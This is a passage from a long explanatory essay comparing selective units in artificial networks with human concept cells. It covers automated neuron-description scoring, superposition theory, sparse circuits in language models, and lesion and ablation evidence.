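Researchers now automate much of this reading. One language model describes a unit based on text that activates it. Another model uses the description to predict which other text will activate the unit, and the accuracy of its predictions becomes the description's score. The method can cover millions of units and sparse autoencoder features, but it still has many of the older problems.

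Some misleading results come from the scoring formula. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures with two checks, starting from correct labels showing which inputs contain a concept. One check removed half the labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The other added as many wrong labels as there were correct ones, which makes it too broad. Any sensible score should fall in both cases, but only five measures passed both checks reliably, including correlation and intersection over union. The lamp unit, which had a mean selectivity of 0.98, scores only 0.24 on correlation and 0.07 on intersection over union.

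Precision among top-activating examples, the share of those examples that fit the unit's label, failed a check of whether it detects overly broad labels. If a unit responds only to pets, all its top images show animals, so the label "animal" gets a perfect score. The paper calls this measure recall because it treats the label as a prediction of when the unit will fire.

The ROC area used for concept cells failed the check for concepts that are too narrow. For example, a unit might respond equally to ten pictures of Jennifer Aniston and ten of Lisa Kudrow, and to none of 980 other pictures. Its area for the label "Aniston" would be 0.995, even though half its responses are to Kudrow. Oikarinen and colleagues found that most of the failures occur when concepts are rare. This is relevant to sparse autoencoder features, which are designed to be active rarely.

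The choice of test passages can also inflate a score. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4's descriptions of units in an older model, GPT-2 XL, with test sets that mixed the passages that activated each unit most with random ones. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 400 of these units. GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. A rule that ignored the descriptions and predicted activity throughout the five strongest passages and none elsewhere reached 0.227. GPT-4 wasn't told which passages those were, so the comparison isn't evidence that it took a shortcut. But a score of this size can come from identifying the active passages without identifying which words in them matter.

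In another common test, a language model judges whether marked words in a passage fit a feature's description. Passages that didn't activate the feature usually had more marks than those that did, so a rule that only counted marks was right 96.9 per cent of the time. The language models were right 83.8 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent. But when Chen removed the difference in marks and retested one of the models, its accuracy hardly changed, so it had probably been using the description. Descriptions also helped one commercial model predict activations in passages cut from ordinary text. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it received the right description, and 0.013 when it received another feature's.

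A good score may not be repeatable, however. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored descriptions of about 250 sparse autoencoder features in each of two language models. When they changed only the random selection of activating examples, the ten best features in one run overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less, on three of their four measures. Average scores barely changed, so they did not reveal this. A feature that scores well on Wikipedia and badly on computer code may be specialised, as they acknowledge, but rankings also changed between two collections of general web text. They recommend repeating an evaluation with several random selections before trusting it.

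Chen found more stability. One model's scores gave 49 features fairly similar rankings on two different sets of passages, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The studies used different features and scoring models, which may explain the difference. A ranking can also be fairly stable overall while its top ten changes. Anyone who picks a few features for closer study relies on the top of the ranking, where the evidence of instability is strongest.

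Even a repeatable score may be weak evidence of what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the autoencoders' features got description scores similar to those of features from trained models. One likely reason is that a random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word even if the network has learned nothing about it. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks.

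A single description can also score well while leaving out much of what a unit does. *DUNE* (2026) reports a unit in a small Gemma model whose description scored 0.93, although the unit responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. Some newer methods therefore produce several descriptions for each unit. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives three descriptions for one GPT-2 XL unit: quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the words "a" and "an" before certain nouns. *NeuronScope* (2026) also counts the distinct meanings it finds for each unit.

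Another remedy is to report several scores. *FADE* (2025) uses four, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) adopts the same ones. One of them, clarity, measures whether new text written to fit the description activates the unit more than random text does. Another, purity, measures how well the description separates text that activates the unit from text that doesn't. If a unit has three meanings, a description that covers only one could have high clarity, but its purity should be low.

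### Testing on new data

A description may fit only the examples that inspired it, so Oikarinen and colleagues advise testing it on data that played no part in writing it. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) applies this principle to artificial data in which the researchers know every concept present. For each feature, they choose the best-matching concept using 25,000 examples and then calculate its score on another 25,000:

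corrected score = (r − p) / (1 − p)

Here r is the share of the feature's firings that occur when the concept is present, and p is the share of all examples that contain the concept. If a feature fires at random and 60 per cent of examples contain the concept, r will also be about 60 per cent and the score will be close to zero. The lamp unit would score 0.07. But a unit that fired for a single lamp and nothing else would score 1, because the formula penalises false alarms but not misses.

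Testing BERT's unit 221 on new Quora questions would probably have confirmed that it responds to questions about songs, and so would not have exposed the problem with that description. Held-out data from the same source helps rule out a description that fits a few examples by luck. To find out whether the description holds more widely, researchers also need to test it on different kinds of text.

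### Ninety pictures or a million

Gale and colleagues had about 8,000 times as many pictures as the 90 or so in a patient's session, and about a hundred times as many units. The larger number of pictures matters most when false alarms are rare. If the lamp unit were a neuron and the patient saw 80 pictures of other things, it would have a 45 per cent chance of responding to none of them and looking perfectly selective. In the collection of 50,000 images, its 500 false alarms would be obvious.

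| Source of error | Recordings from patients | Artificial networks |
|---|---|---|
| Too few inputs | Severe | Small for the kinds of input collected |
| Unrecorded units | Nearly all neurons, especially quiet ones | None, if researchers record every unit |
| Noise and mixed signals | Responses vary, and spike sorting can fail | Almost none |
| Choice of inputs | Mostly familiar people and places | Remains, as with BERT's unit 221 |
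| Choice of labels | Depends on what researchers think to test | Remains, as with AlexNet's categories |
| Choice of threshold | Changes which responses count | Remains, as with the Monarch unit |

A larger collection of images is also harder to label, a problem that patient studies mostly avoid. Neuroscientists know what is in each of their 90 pictures because they chose them individually. AI researchers can easily record a unit's response to a million images, but someone still has to find out which images contain the concept. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that it would cost about $600 to have three people label every image in a standard collection for one unit's description.

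The people Oikarinen and colleagues hired to judge whether images showed a concept were wrong about 13 per cent of the time. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, and mistakes are equally likely in both directions, a single rater will report it wrongly about 150 times for each correct report. A unit that detected the concept perfectly would then seem to miss almost all the images labelled as showing it. The researchers cut the cost of an accurate estimate about 150-fold by showing people mainly the images most likely to affect the result, correcting for the bias this introduced, and using the raters' error rate to combine several people's answers.

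The difference in sampling also makes it hard to compare artificial units with concept cells. Gale and colleagues found no unit in AlexNet that passed the no-overlap test, whereas the Aniston neuron passed a version of it. But the neuron's test involved separating only seven pictures from 80, while the AlexNet test involved separating each category from more than 700,000 photographs. The AlexNet unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, must have an ROC area of at least 0.91 for Monarchs. This is well within the range of 0.76 to 1.00 for the invariant units reported in 2005, even though nearly all the photographs above the unit's best threshold show something other than Monarchs. To find out whether concept cells are more selective, researchers would have to test them and artificial units on the same pictures, with the same number of pictures from each class and the same threshold for a response.

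## Why would a network give a concept its own unit, or share units among concepts?

Training produced the Obama unit in Qwen2.5-7B without anyone designing it, so a dedicated unit should help a network under some conditions and be a waste under others. Two theories with similar names describe such conditions. Psychologists use "superposition catastrophe" for the confusion that can arise when two distributed patterns are active at the same time, and they usually present it as a reason for dedicated units. AI researchers use "superposition" to mean that a network stores more feature directions than it has units, and they usually present it as the reason so few units have a single meaning.

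### Two patterns at once

Suppose three on-off units represent concept A as 110, B as 011 and C as 101. Each is easy to identify on its own. But any two of them together switch on all three units, so an observer who sees 111 can't tell which pair is active. If A, B and C each had their own unit, A and B together would give 110, and no other combination would. The University of Bristol's *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014) makes the same point with units for Rachel, Monica and Joey, three characters from *Friends*.

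The pairs in this example are confused only because each unit is either on or off. If activations add up, the three pairs give 121, 112 and 211, which are all different. But addition doesn't always help. In the earlier code, which represents each person with two of five units, Ann and Eva together give 11110, and so do Ben and Dev.

Dedicated units help only if they represent the right things. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, recounts Frank Rosenblatt's 1961 example, in which one unit responds to triangles, one to squares, one to anything in the upper half of the view and one to anything in the lower half. Each unit has a clear meaning, but when all four are active, their activity doesn't show whether the triangle is above or below the square.

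### Training networks to remember several words

Bowers and three colleagues tested whether this problem pushes networks towards dedicated units in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014). They used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry activity from one step to the next. Each network had 200 hidden units and received a list of one, three, five or seven short words, then had to switch on the output units for all of them at once. A unit counted as localist for a word if its activation for that word differed by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, from its activation for every other word.

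With a vocabulary of 30 words, every network learned the task perfectly. Localist units became more common as the lists grew longer and as the input patterns for different words overlapped more. In the hardest condition, an average of 21 of the 30 words had their own localist unit.

When the vocabulary had 300 words, more than the number of hidden units, no unit was selective for a word. Some were selective for a letter instead.

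| Words per list | Final accuracy | Letter-selective units, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 6 |
| 5 | 80% | 28 |
| 7 | 20% | 28 |

The trend fits the theory, since a network that holds one word at a time can't confuse it with another. But letter units alone can't solve the problem. Each word consisted of an initial consonant, a vowel and a final consonant. If seven words have no letters in common, their letters can form 343 combinations, about a hundred of which would be in the vocabulary. To recall the right seven, the network also needs information about which letters belong together.

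Martin, who has also published with Bowers, tried and failed to reproduce these results. In two sets of 40 networks, no unit reached the 0.5 threshold. Longer lists did not produce more selective units, even when Martin lowered the threshold for words to 0.1. Networks with a more powerful kind of recurrent unit recalled 98 per cent of the seven-word lists from the large vocabulary, although none of their units was selective for a word or a letter.

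Martin also examined networks before any training. With the small vocabulary and starting weights drawn as in the original study, 35 to 42 of the 200 units passed the lower threshold for words, compared with 40 to 45 after training. One untrained unit scored 0.498, just short of counting as localist. A unit can therefore be selective simply because of the network's random starting weights.

These experiments were not an exact replication, because networks with the original settings failed to learn in Martin's software. Random starting weights don't explain the 2014 results, since the effect of list length appeared in networks that all started with the same kind of weights. But Martin's networks show that a network can hold seven words at once without dedicating units to words or letters. The pressure that Bowers and his colleagues described may exist in some networks, but it doesn't exist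 in all of them.

The 2014 study also recorded responses only to single words. When Martin checked every position in a list, only about a third of the selective units kept the same preference throughout. Calling the others detectors for a word or letter would have been misleading.

### Other reasons for a dedicated unit

A dedicated unit may also help a network handle new combinations. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, trained networks to recall lists of words in order. A network trained on 30 words failed almost completely on new words, while one trained on 300 recalled them well and had units selective for letters. A unit for "b" can be reused in any word that contains the letter, including one the network has never seen. According to Martin, the network trained on 30 words had no localist units but could still recall lists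 of familiar words, which is further evidence that a network can avoid the catastrophe without them.

Some networks develop selective units even when they handle one item at a time. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) describes a network that learned to identify people from several photographs of each. Sixteen of its 500 hidden units responded selectively to one face. A network that learned to match random patterns to other random patterns had a distributed code instead.

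Martin's experiments with handwritten digits suggest that a single unit can detect a class more easily if its members share something that other inputs lack. When Martin added a four-pixel mark to every image of a particular digit, units became more selective for that digit. When Martin shuffled the images of several digits together, so that the members of a class no longer looked alike, selectivity fell.

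Whether a feature gets its own unit probably also depends on how much it helps with the task. Martin cites a study by Karpathy and colleagues (2016), who trained networks to predict the next character in a text. Networks trained on computer code had units that tracked whether the text was inside an "if" statement, but networks trained on *War and Peace*, where "if" is much less useful for predicting what comes next, had no such units.

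### Storing more features than there are units

A language model could use far more properties of text, or features, than it has units. Most of these features are rare. Few words refer to Martin Luther King, for example, but detecting the ones that do is useful. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how small networks handle this shortage of units. Each network compresses a list of feature strengths into a smaller number of units, then reconstructs the list from them. Training reduces the squared differences between the original and reconstructed strengths, giving more weight to important features.

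For three features, the network computes:

activations = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃

restored xᵢ = ReLU(dᵢ · activations + bᵢ)

Here x₁ is the strength of the first feature and d₁ is its direction. The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The constant bᵢ is zero in this example.

Two units can hold three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

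d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of them is −1/2. This is their interference, the amount by which one feature changes the reading of another. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, the correct values. Without the ReLU, both readings of −1/2 would be errors. Elhage and colleagues explain that a linear network therefore never gains by storing more features than it has units.

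If the first two features are both active, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, which become 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The network identifies the right two features but restores them at half their strength. If all three are active, the directions cancel out and both units have an activation of zero, the same as when no feature is active. Sharing units therefore brings back the older problem of blended patterns.

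Whether sharing is worth the error it causes depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each feature is fully on with probability p and otherwise off, independently of the others. The network could give the first two features a unit each and always restore the third as p, the best constant guess. Its average squared error would be p(1 − p). If it instead uses the three shared directions, the squared error is 1/2 when exactly two features are on and 3 when all three are, so the average is 1.5p²(1 + p).

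| How often each feature is on | Error with two dedicated units | Error with three shared directions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 33.3% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |

Sharing is better whenever p is below one third. As features become rarer, the loss from ignoring one falls roughly in proportion to p, but the loss from sharing falls roughly in proportion to p squared, because it arises only when features occur together.

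The trained networks behaved similarly. Elhage and colleagues trained one network with two units on five features of differing importance. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

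A network can give an important feature its own dimension while less important features share dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that more frequent features tend to be better represented in a similar small network, and that weight decay, which discourages large weights during training, changes the degree of superposition. These findings fit Goh and colleagues' impression that CLIP was more likely to have a unit for a person who appeared often in its training images. But CLIP is far more complicated than these networks, and Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear which of their results apply to real models.

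### Why a feature might still line up with a unit

A feature can have its own dimension without having its own unit. In the three-direction example, rotating the whole triangle by any angle would change the mixture of features each unit responds to. The network would still work just as well, because the ReLU comes after the readings and the two units have no nonlinear function of their own.

However, rotating the features can lose information if each unit applies a ReLU to its own activation. Suppose feature A is stored as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1). The ReLU leaves both unchanged. Now rotate them by 45 degrees, so that A is (0.71, 0.71) and B is (−0.71, 0.71). The ReLU removes the negative part of B. When A and B are both active, the result is (0, 1.41), which is also the result when B alone is active at double strength. The aligned code keeps these two cases distinct.

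Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the directions of individual units are special. This makes features tend to line up with units, but the advantage of storing extra features works against that alignment. The shape of the nonlinear function also matters. Bowers describes early experiments by Berkeley and colleagues, who found some localist units in networks whose units had a bell-shaped response, but none in networks with the more usual S-shaped response.

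A unit can be polysemantic even when a network stores no more features than it has units, because the features may not line up with the units. This happened in the earlier example, where two units stored just two features, French and edible. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists this as one of three ways a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. Finding a polysemantic unit therefore doesn't show that a network stores more features than it has units.

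### Selective and shared at the same time

An MTL neuron that responds to an estimated 50 to 150 objects is still highly selective. If a patient knows 20,000 things, a neuron that responds to 108 of them doesn't respond to the other 99.5 per cent. The neuron is also shared among those 108 things. Finding a concept cell therefore isn't evidence against an overlapping code, because a sparse overlapping code consists of such cells.

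A code like this also avoids most of the confusion that dedicated units are supposed to prevent. If each thing activates a random 0.54 per cent of a billion neurons, that is about 5.4 million cells, and any two things share only about 29,000. Suppose a patient has seven people in mind at once. All the cells for those seven are active, but only about 4 per cent of the cells for an eighth person are. Related people probably share more cells than this, but the gap is so wide that the brain could easily tell who is in mind. The catastrophe is a good argument against dense codes, but it doesn't favour a localist code over a sparse one.

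Bowers interprets the estimate differently, citing a localist model of reading that has a unit for each of about 30,000 words. A typical unit in the model responds to about 50 words in all, most strongly to its own and more weakly to similar ones. So counting the things that activate a cell can't rule out a localist code. But patients' neurons in the MTL often respond about equally to two things, which does count against a localist code there.

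A shortage of neurons is also an unlikely reason for sharing in the MTL. With a billion neurons and 20,000 things to represent, the MTL could give each thing 50,000 neurons of its own. If the MTL does share neurons between things, one possible reason is that shared neurons link related people and places, as De Falco and colleagues propose.

### What brains and artificial networks have to economise on

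Brains have at least two reasons to keep few neurons active. One is that every spike uses energy, so a code with fewer spikes uses less. This favours sparse codes whether or not each neuron is dedicated to one concept.

The other reason is fast learning. People can remember an event that happened once, so the hippocampus has to store new memories quickly without damaging old ones. Bowers and colleagues trace the usual explanation to David Marr, who suggested in 1971 that the hippocampus uses a very sparse code to keep memories apart. Learning changes the connections of active cells, so storing one memory will alter many of the connections that hold another if the two share half their cells, but very few if they share half a per cent. Networks with dense codes often forget old material rapidly when they have to learn something new quickly, a problem known as catastrophic interference.

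When similar things have overlapping patterns, what a network learns about one carries over to the others. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, which McClelland and two colleagues proposed in 1995, the cortex learns slowly with overlapping patterns that help it generalise, and the hippocampus learns quickly with sparse ones. On this account, researchers should expect to find very selective cells mainly in the hippocampus, and those cells are a poor guide to how the rest of the brain represents concepts.

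Most artificial networks work under different constraints. Training adjusts their weights to reduce errors, and in a standard layer an active unit takes no more computation than a silent one. Language models learn gradually from a mixture of texts in which most topics keep coming back, so new material is less likely to erase what they learned from old material. But they have far fewer units than the MTL has neurons. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has about 459,000 units of the kind researchers usually study, and these have to support everything the model can do. This shortage is an obvious reason for concepts to share units, and it doesn't apply to the MTL.

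### Are language models sparse in their units?

Researchers who expected heavy sharing mostly stopped looking for meaning in single units and turned to learned feature directions, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) argues that interpretable features are typically combinations of extremely many units, each with its own nonlinear function, so tracing a computation unit by unit produces an unmanageably large circuit or mixes up different behaviours. It proposes using a transcoder, a second network that imitates part of a language model with more units than that part has, few of which are active at once.

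In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that circuits described unit by unit have to be large. They argue that earlier comparisons measured units in the wrong place. The units are in a part of each layer called the MLP, which computes a long list of activations, each with its own nonlinear function, and then mixes them into a shorter list of outputs. Earlier studies used the outputs, which have no nonlinear function of their own, so features have no reason to line up with them.

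Arora and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B chose the right verb for a subject, as in "The parents are" rather than "The parents is". A circuit here is a set of units or features that can produce the model's preference while everything else is held at its average activation. The preference should also disappear when the circuit is held at its average instead. Circuits made of MLP activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. They were somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, but the difference disappeared when Arora and colleagues used a better method to choose the units. About 200 units were then enough for a nearly perfect score on both checks.

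A small circuit shows that a task needs few units, not that each unit has one meaning, since each might also take part in hundreds of other tasks. Plaut and McClelland's distinction between sparsity and perplexity applies here because Arora and colleagues measured how many units a behaviour needs, but not how many unrelated things each unit responds to.

Their second example shows the difference. They asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and their method found 257 important units. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". Changing a group's activations usually changed the answer in the expected way. For instance, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states.

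But the Dallas group contains no unit for Dallas alone. One of its two units responds mainly to Houston, according to its description, and the other to various places in Texas. The "say Austin" group includes a unit for words that end in "un". These units look more like members of an overlapping code than like grandmother cells. The researchers also chose the 23 units for their descriptions, which a language model wrote, so the selection favours units that are easy to interpret.

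Most of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled were only weakly correlated with even the best-matching unit, which still supports learned directions. Small circuits of units are compatible with this evidence, because a feature can be spread thinly over thousands of units while a particular behaviour depends mostly on a few hundred. The choice of behaviour also matters. Whether a noun is singular or plural affects a large share of English sentences, so it is useful for a network to store it clearly. A search for units that identify one obscure person might give a different result.

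Learned features also have problems. Arora and colleagues point out that an autoencoder reproduces a model's activations only approximately, so its features miss part of the computation. The features can also split into narrower ones or absorb one another. The researchers recommend comparing any new method of finding features with plain MLP units. They also suggest that newer designs may be making units sparser, since many models now send each input through only some of their MLPs.

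Another approach is to change the training so that features are less free to spread across units. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models in which most weights are forced to be zero, leaving each unit with only a few connections. A feature spread over many units is hard to use in such a model, because reading it would take many connections. The circuits for simple tasks often contained units that matched natural concepts, joined by a few easily understood connections. But for a given model size, sparser weights made the models less capable, as one would expect if ordinary language models benefit from sharing units among concepts.

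## Does anything depend on a single selective unit?

As the codes for eight people showed, a unit's selectivity doesn't determine whether anything depends on it. A unit is necessary for a task if the system fails at the task without it. It is sufficient if activating it produces the result while everything else works normally. A system can also use a unit that is neither necessary nor sufficient, just as every vote for a candidate who wins by a large majority counts towards the result, though no single vote decides it.

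### Recognising people without the medial temporal lobe

Surgeons have removed much of the brain region that contains concept cells, but never the concept cells alone. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* lists the hippocampal formation, the amygdala and the entorhinal cortex among the tissue that H.M. lost on both sides. He was one of ten patients in a 1957 report by William Scoville and Brenda Milner. According to *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function*, his perception, abstract thinking and reasoning were unaffected, but all eight patients in the report who had lost hippocampal tissue on both sides had a similar memory deficit.

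A person can see a face clearly without knowing whose it is, so normal perception doesn't settle whether recognition needs concept cells. H.M.'s nearly normal results on tests of general knowledge come closer to settling it. Arruda and Quian Quiroga note that researchers later attributed his subtle deficits to damage outside the MTL, in the anterior temporal lobe. *Memory as Social Glue* describes another patient, K.C., who lost nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides in a motorcycle accident and also had damage to the amygdala and parahippocampal cortex. He could no longer relive any event from his past, but he still knew most of the facts he had learned about himself and the world before the accident.

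If people can still recognise someone familiar after losing most of the cells that signal that person, no single one of those cells is necessary for recognition. The evidence doesn't rule out that a healthy brain could still use them. An intact MTL might make recognition faster or more reliable. H.M. and K.C. also each kept some MTL tissue.

Damage elsewhere can have nearly the opposite effect. *Modality-Specific and Multimodal ‘Associative’ Forms of Face and Voice Recognition Disorders* describes P.V., who had extensive damage throughout the right temporal lobe after an infection. P.V. could tell faces apart and had no disorder of episodic memory, but had great difficulty identifying familiar people from their faces or voices. This suggests that identifying people depends on tissue that H.M. and K.C. had at least partly kept, but P.V.'s damage was too widespread to show which tissue.

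The tasks H.M. failed are a better guide to what concept cells might do. He could not learn to recognise the hospital staff. In the 2009 recordings, some patients had neurons that responded to researchers they had met only a day or so earlier. MTL neurons can also encode a new association after a trial or two. Perhaps cells like these help people learn who a new acquaintance is. But the surgery removed every other kind of cell in the area too, so H.M.'s failure can't show which cells he needed.

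A lesion can also impair a task by disturbing tissue outside the damaged area. *Network-wide abnormalities explain memory variability in hippocampal amnesia* reports that patients with a smaller hippocampus tended to have worse memory. In several kinds of test, this relationship was fully accounted for by reduced activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, a distant region at the back of the brain. The patients did badly on every test of recall and recognition except recognising recently seen faces. Even learning about new people may therefore depend only partly on the hippocampus, though a person can find a face familiar without being able to say whose it is.

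### Firing before recall

Concept cells are also active when people remember. When patients freely recall video clips they have just watched, neurons in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex that responded to a clip tend to fire again in the three seconds before the patient starts to talk about it. In the story experiment by Niediek and colleagues, concept cells fired in the five seconds before a picture appeared as feedback on the patient's answer. That firing is harder to interpret because the patient spoke the name during those five seconds, and some concept cells respond to spoken names, so the cells may have been responding to the sound.

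The sound of the name can't explain this earlier firing, but the evidence is still correlational. The neurons might help bring the clip to mind, or another part of the brain might retrieve the memory and then activate them. To find out which is true, researchers would have to prevent the neurons from firing and see whether the patient still remembered the clip.

### Controlling a picture by thinking

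Cerf, Thiruvengadam and colleagues (2010), in *On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons*, let patients control a picture with their neurons. For each of 12 patients, the team chose four MTL neurons that each responded to a different image. Each trial briefly showed a target, such as Marilyn Monroe, then an equal blend of the target and one of the other three images. The patient had to make the target clearer by thinking about it. Every tenth of a second, a computer adjusted the blend according to how the four neurons fired. If the Monroe neuron fired more strongly than the neuron for the competing image, Monroe became more visible.

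*An extension of the localist representation theory* reports that patients made the target fully visible in 596 of 864 trials (69 per cent). The competing image became fully visible in 202 trials, and time ran out in the other 66. Excluding the trials that timed out, patients succeeded about three times in four. According to Caltech's *Controlling Individual Cortical Nerve Cells by Human Thought*, they could sometimes recover even when the competing image made up 90 per cent of the blend. The blend influences the neurons, so if patients had merely reacted to the screen, an image that was already dominant should have stayed dominant.

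This experiment provides causal evidence about only two steps. The researchers chose the target image, so the instruction to think of it caused the change in firing. The firing then changed the picture because the researchers had programmed the computer to respond to it. Neither step shows that the neurons helped the patient to think of Monroe. A computer connected to a heart-rate monitor could brighten a picture whenever the patient thought of something exciting, but that would not show that the heart stores the thought.

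The patients' strategies also complicate the result. Some thought of the picture, while others repeated the name aloud or stared at one part of the image. The sound of the name "Marilyn Monroe" could itself activate the neuron. *Selective visual attention to drive cognitive brain–machine interfaces* also points out that the computer used only four neurons. Success therefore means little more than that the neuron for the target fired more or the others fired less. Christof Koch, one of the researchers, told Caltech that the effort to think of one person leaves the vast majority of cells for other people untouched, which may be true, but recordings of four chosen neurons can't establish it.

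### Firing together during sleep

Many neuroscientists believe that the brain strengthens new memories during slow-wave sleep by reactivating the neurons that took part in the original experience. In rats, hippocampal place cells fire when the animal is in a particular location, and they fire again during sleep in the order the rat visited those locations. Niediek and colleagues looked for something similar in people who had learned a story in the evening.

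Researchers counted each neuron's spikes in quarter-second intervals and measured how closely the counts of two neurons rose and fell together. During slow-wave sleep, pairs of hippocampal concept cells had an average correlation of 0.039, compared with 0.018 for pairs of unresponsive neurons with similar firing rates. The difference was greater during ripples, brief bursts of fast electrical activity that many researchers associate with strengthening memories. During ripples, the average was 0.18 for concept cells and 0.04 for unresponsive neurons, although the concept-cell figure comes from only 13 pairs.

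The neurons did not follow the order of the story. Of 28 hippocampal pairs with a clear firing order during slow-wave sleep, 11 matched the story and 17 reversed it. With so few pairs, the true share that match could be anywhere from about 22 to 59 per cent, so the study could easily have missed a weak tendency to follow the story's order. Niediek and colleagues suggest that the result differs from that in rats because a rat's brain can assign place cells to new locations in a convenient order. Concept cells, by contrast, already have their preferences before the patient hears the story.

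It is less certain that learning the story caused the neurons to fire together. Every story included all the pictures that had driven a selective neuron that morning, so the researchers had no concept cells for things outside the story to compare with. They did check whether pairs of neurons that fired together during recall also did so at other times. Joint firing during recall had a correlation of 0.20 with joint firing during slow-wave sleep and 0.22 with joint firing before patients saw the story. Only the sleep correlation was statistically significant, but it came from about twice as many pairs. In favour of learning, the pairs that were most and least correlated during recall did not differ significantly before the story. Even if learning did link the cells, the experiment was correlational and can't show that their joint firing preserved the memory.

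### Why silencing one concept cell would reveal little

Researchers have interfered with memory cells more directly in mice. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* describes experiments in which they genetically labelled the hippocampal neurons active while a mouse learned to fear a place. Silencing those neurons later disrupted the memory, and exciting them in a harmless place made the mouse show fear there. The neurons were therefore necessary for normal recall and, with the rest of the brain intact, sufficient to trigger it. But the experiments manipulated groups of neurons, so they don't show that any single neuron was necessary or sufficient.

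Doctors can stimulate the human MTL with electrodes. *Human single-neuron activity is modulated by intracranial theta burst stimulation* describes an experiment in which patients viewed pictures and, after half of them, received one second of stimulation to the amygdala. Neurons, including some in the hippocampus, responded in various ways. This is a causal intervention, but an electric current affects many cells at once and can't target only the ones that respond to Jennifer Aniston.

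No one has silenced a single concept cell in a person, but doing so would probably have no measurable effect, whether the neurons that respond to a picture are all copies of a grandmother cell or members of an overlapping code. At the sparseness that Waydo and colleagues estimated, a typical picture activates more than five million MTL neurons, and even the much lower estimate for the quietest group implies about 600,000.

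Even the operation in Lettvin's joke, which removed every neuron for one person, might not show whether the brain uses a localist or an overlapping code. The patient would lose only that person if the code were localist, but would also lose a few of the neurons for everyone else if it were overlapping. If each thing activates a random 0.54 per cent of neurons, the operation would remove 0.54 per cent of the neurons for an unrelated person. For a close associate, the loss might be about 4 per cent, judging by the shared responses that De Falco and colleagues found. The patient could probably still remember both the associate and the unrelated person.

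### Removing units from image networks

In artificial networks, researchers can remove any unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this to test whether selective units matter more than others. They studied three networks, one trained to classify handwritten digits, one small photographs, and one the large ImageNet collection. In the two photograph networks, they treated each feature map as one unit. A feature map is a group of units that respond to the same pattern, each at a different position in the image. The team held one unit at zero, measured how much worse the network classified images, then restored the unit and moved on to the next.

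A unit's selectivity, measured by the mean selectivity score described earlier, was a poor guide to its importance. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In the network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units could be misleading, but they cautioned that they measured selectivity for whole classes, such as dogs, and not for features such as fur.

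In the same kind of experiment, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that removing a single unit can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on pictures of waterfalls by 50 points.

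This difference in measurement reconciles the two studies. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the overall average by only 0.06 points, because the other 364 classes dilute it. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the class that suffered most. Overall accuracy depends more on units that help with many classes, so it understates how much a selective unit matters to its own class.

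Choosing the worst-affected of 365 classes exaggerates the effect somewhat, since at least one is likely to suffer by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, each a mixture of many units. Removing a single unit usually did more damage to one class than removing a random direction did. The affected classes also tended to match the images that activated the unit, which would be unlikely if the damage were random.

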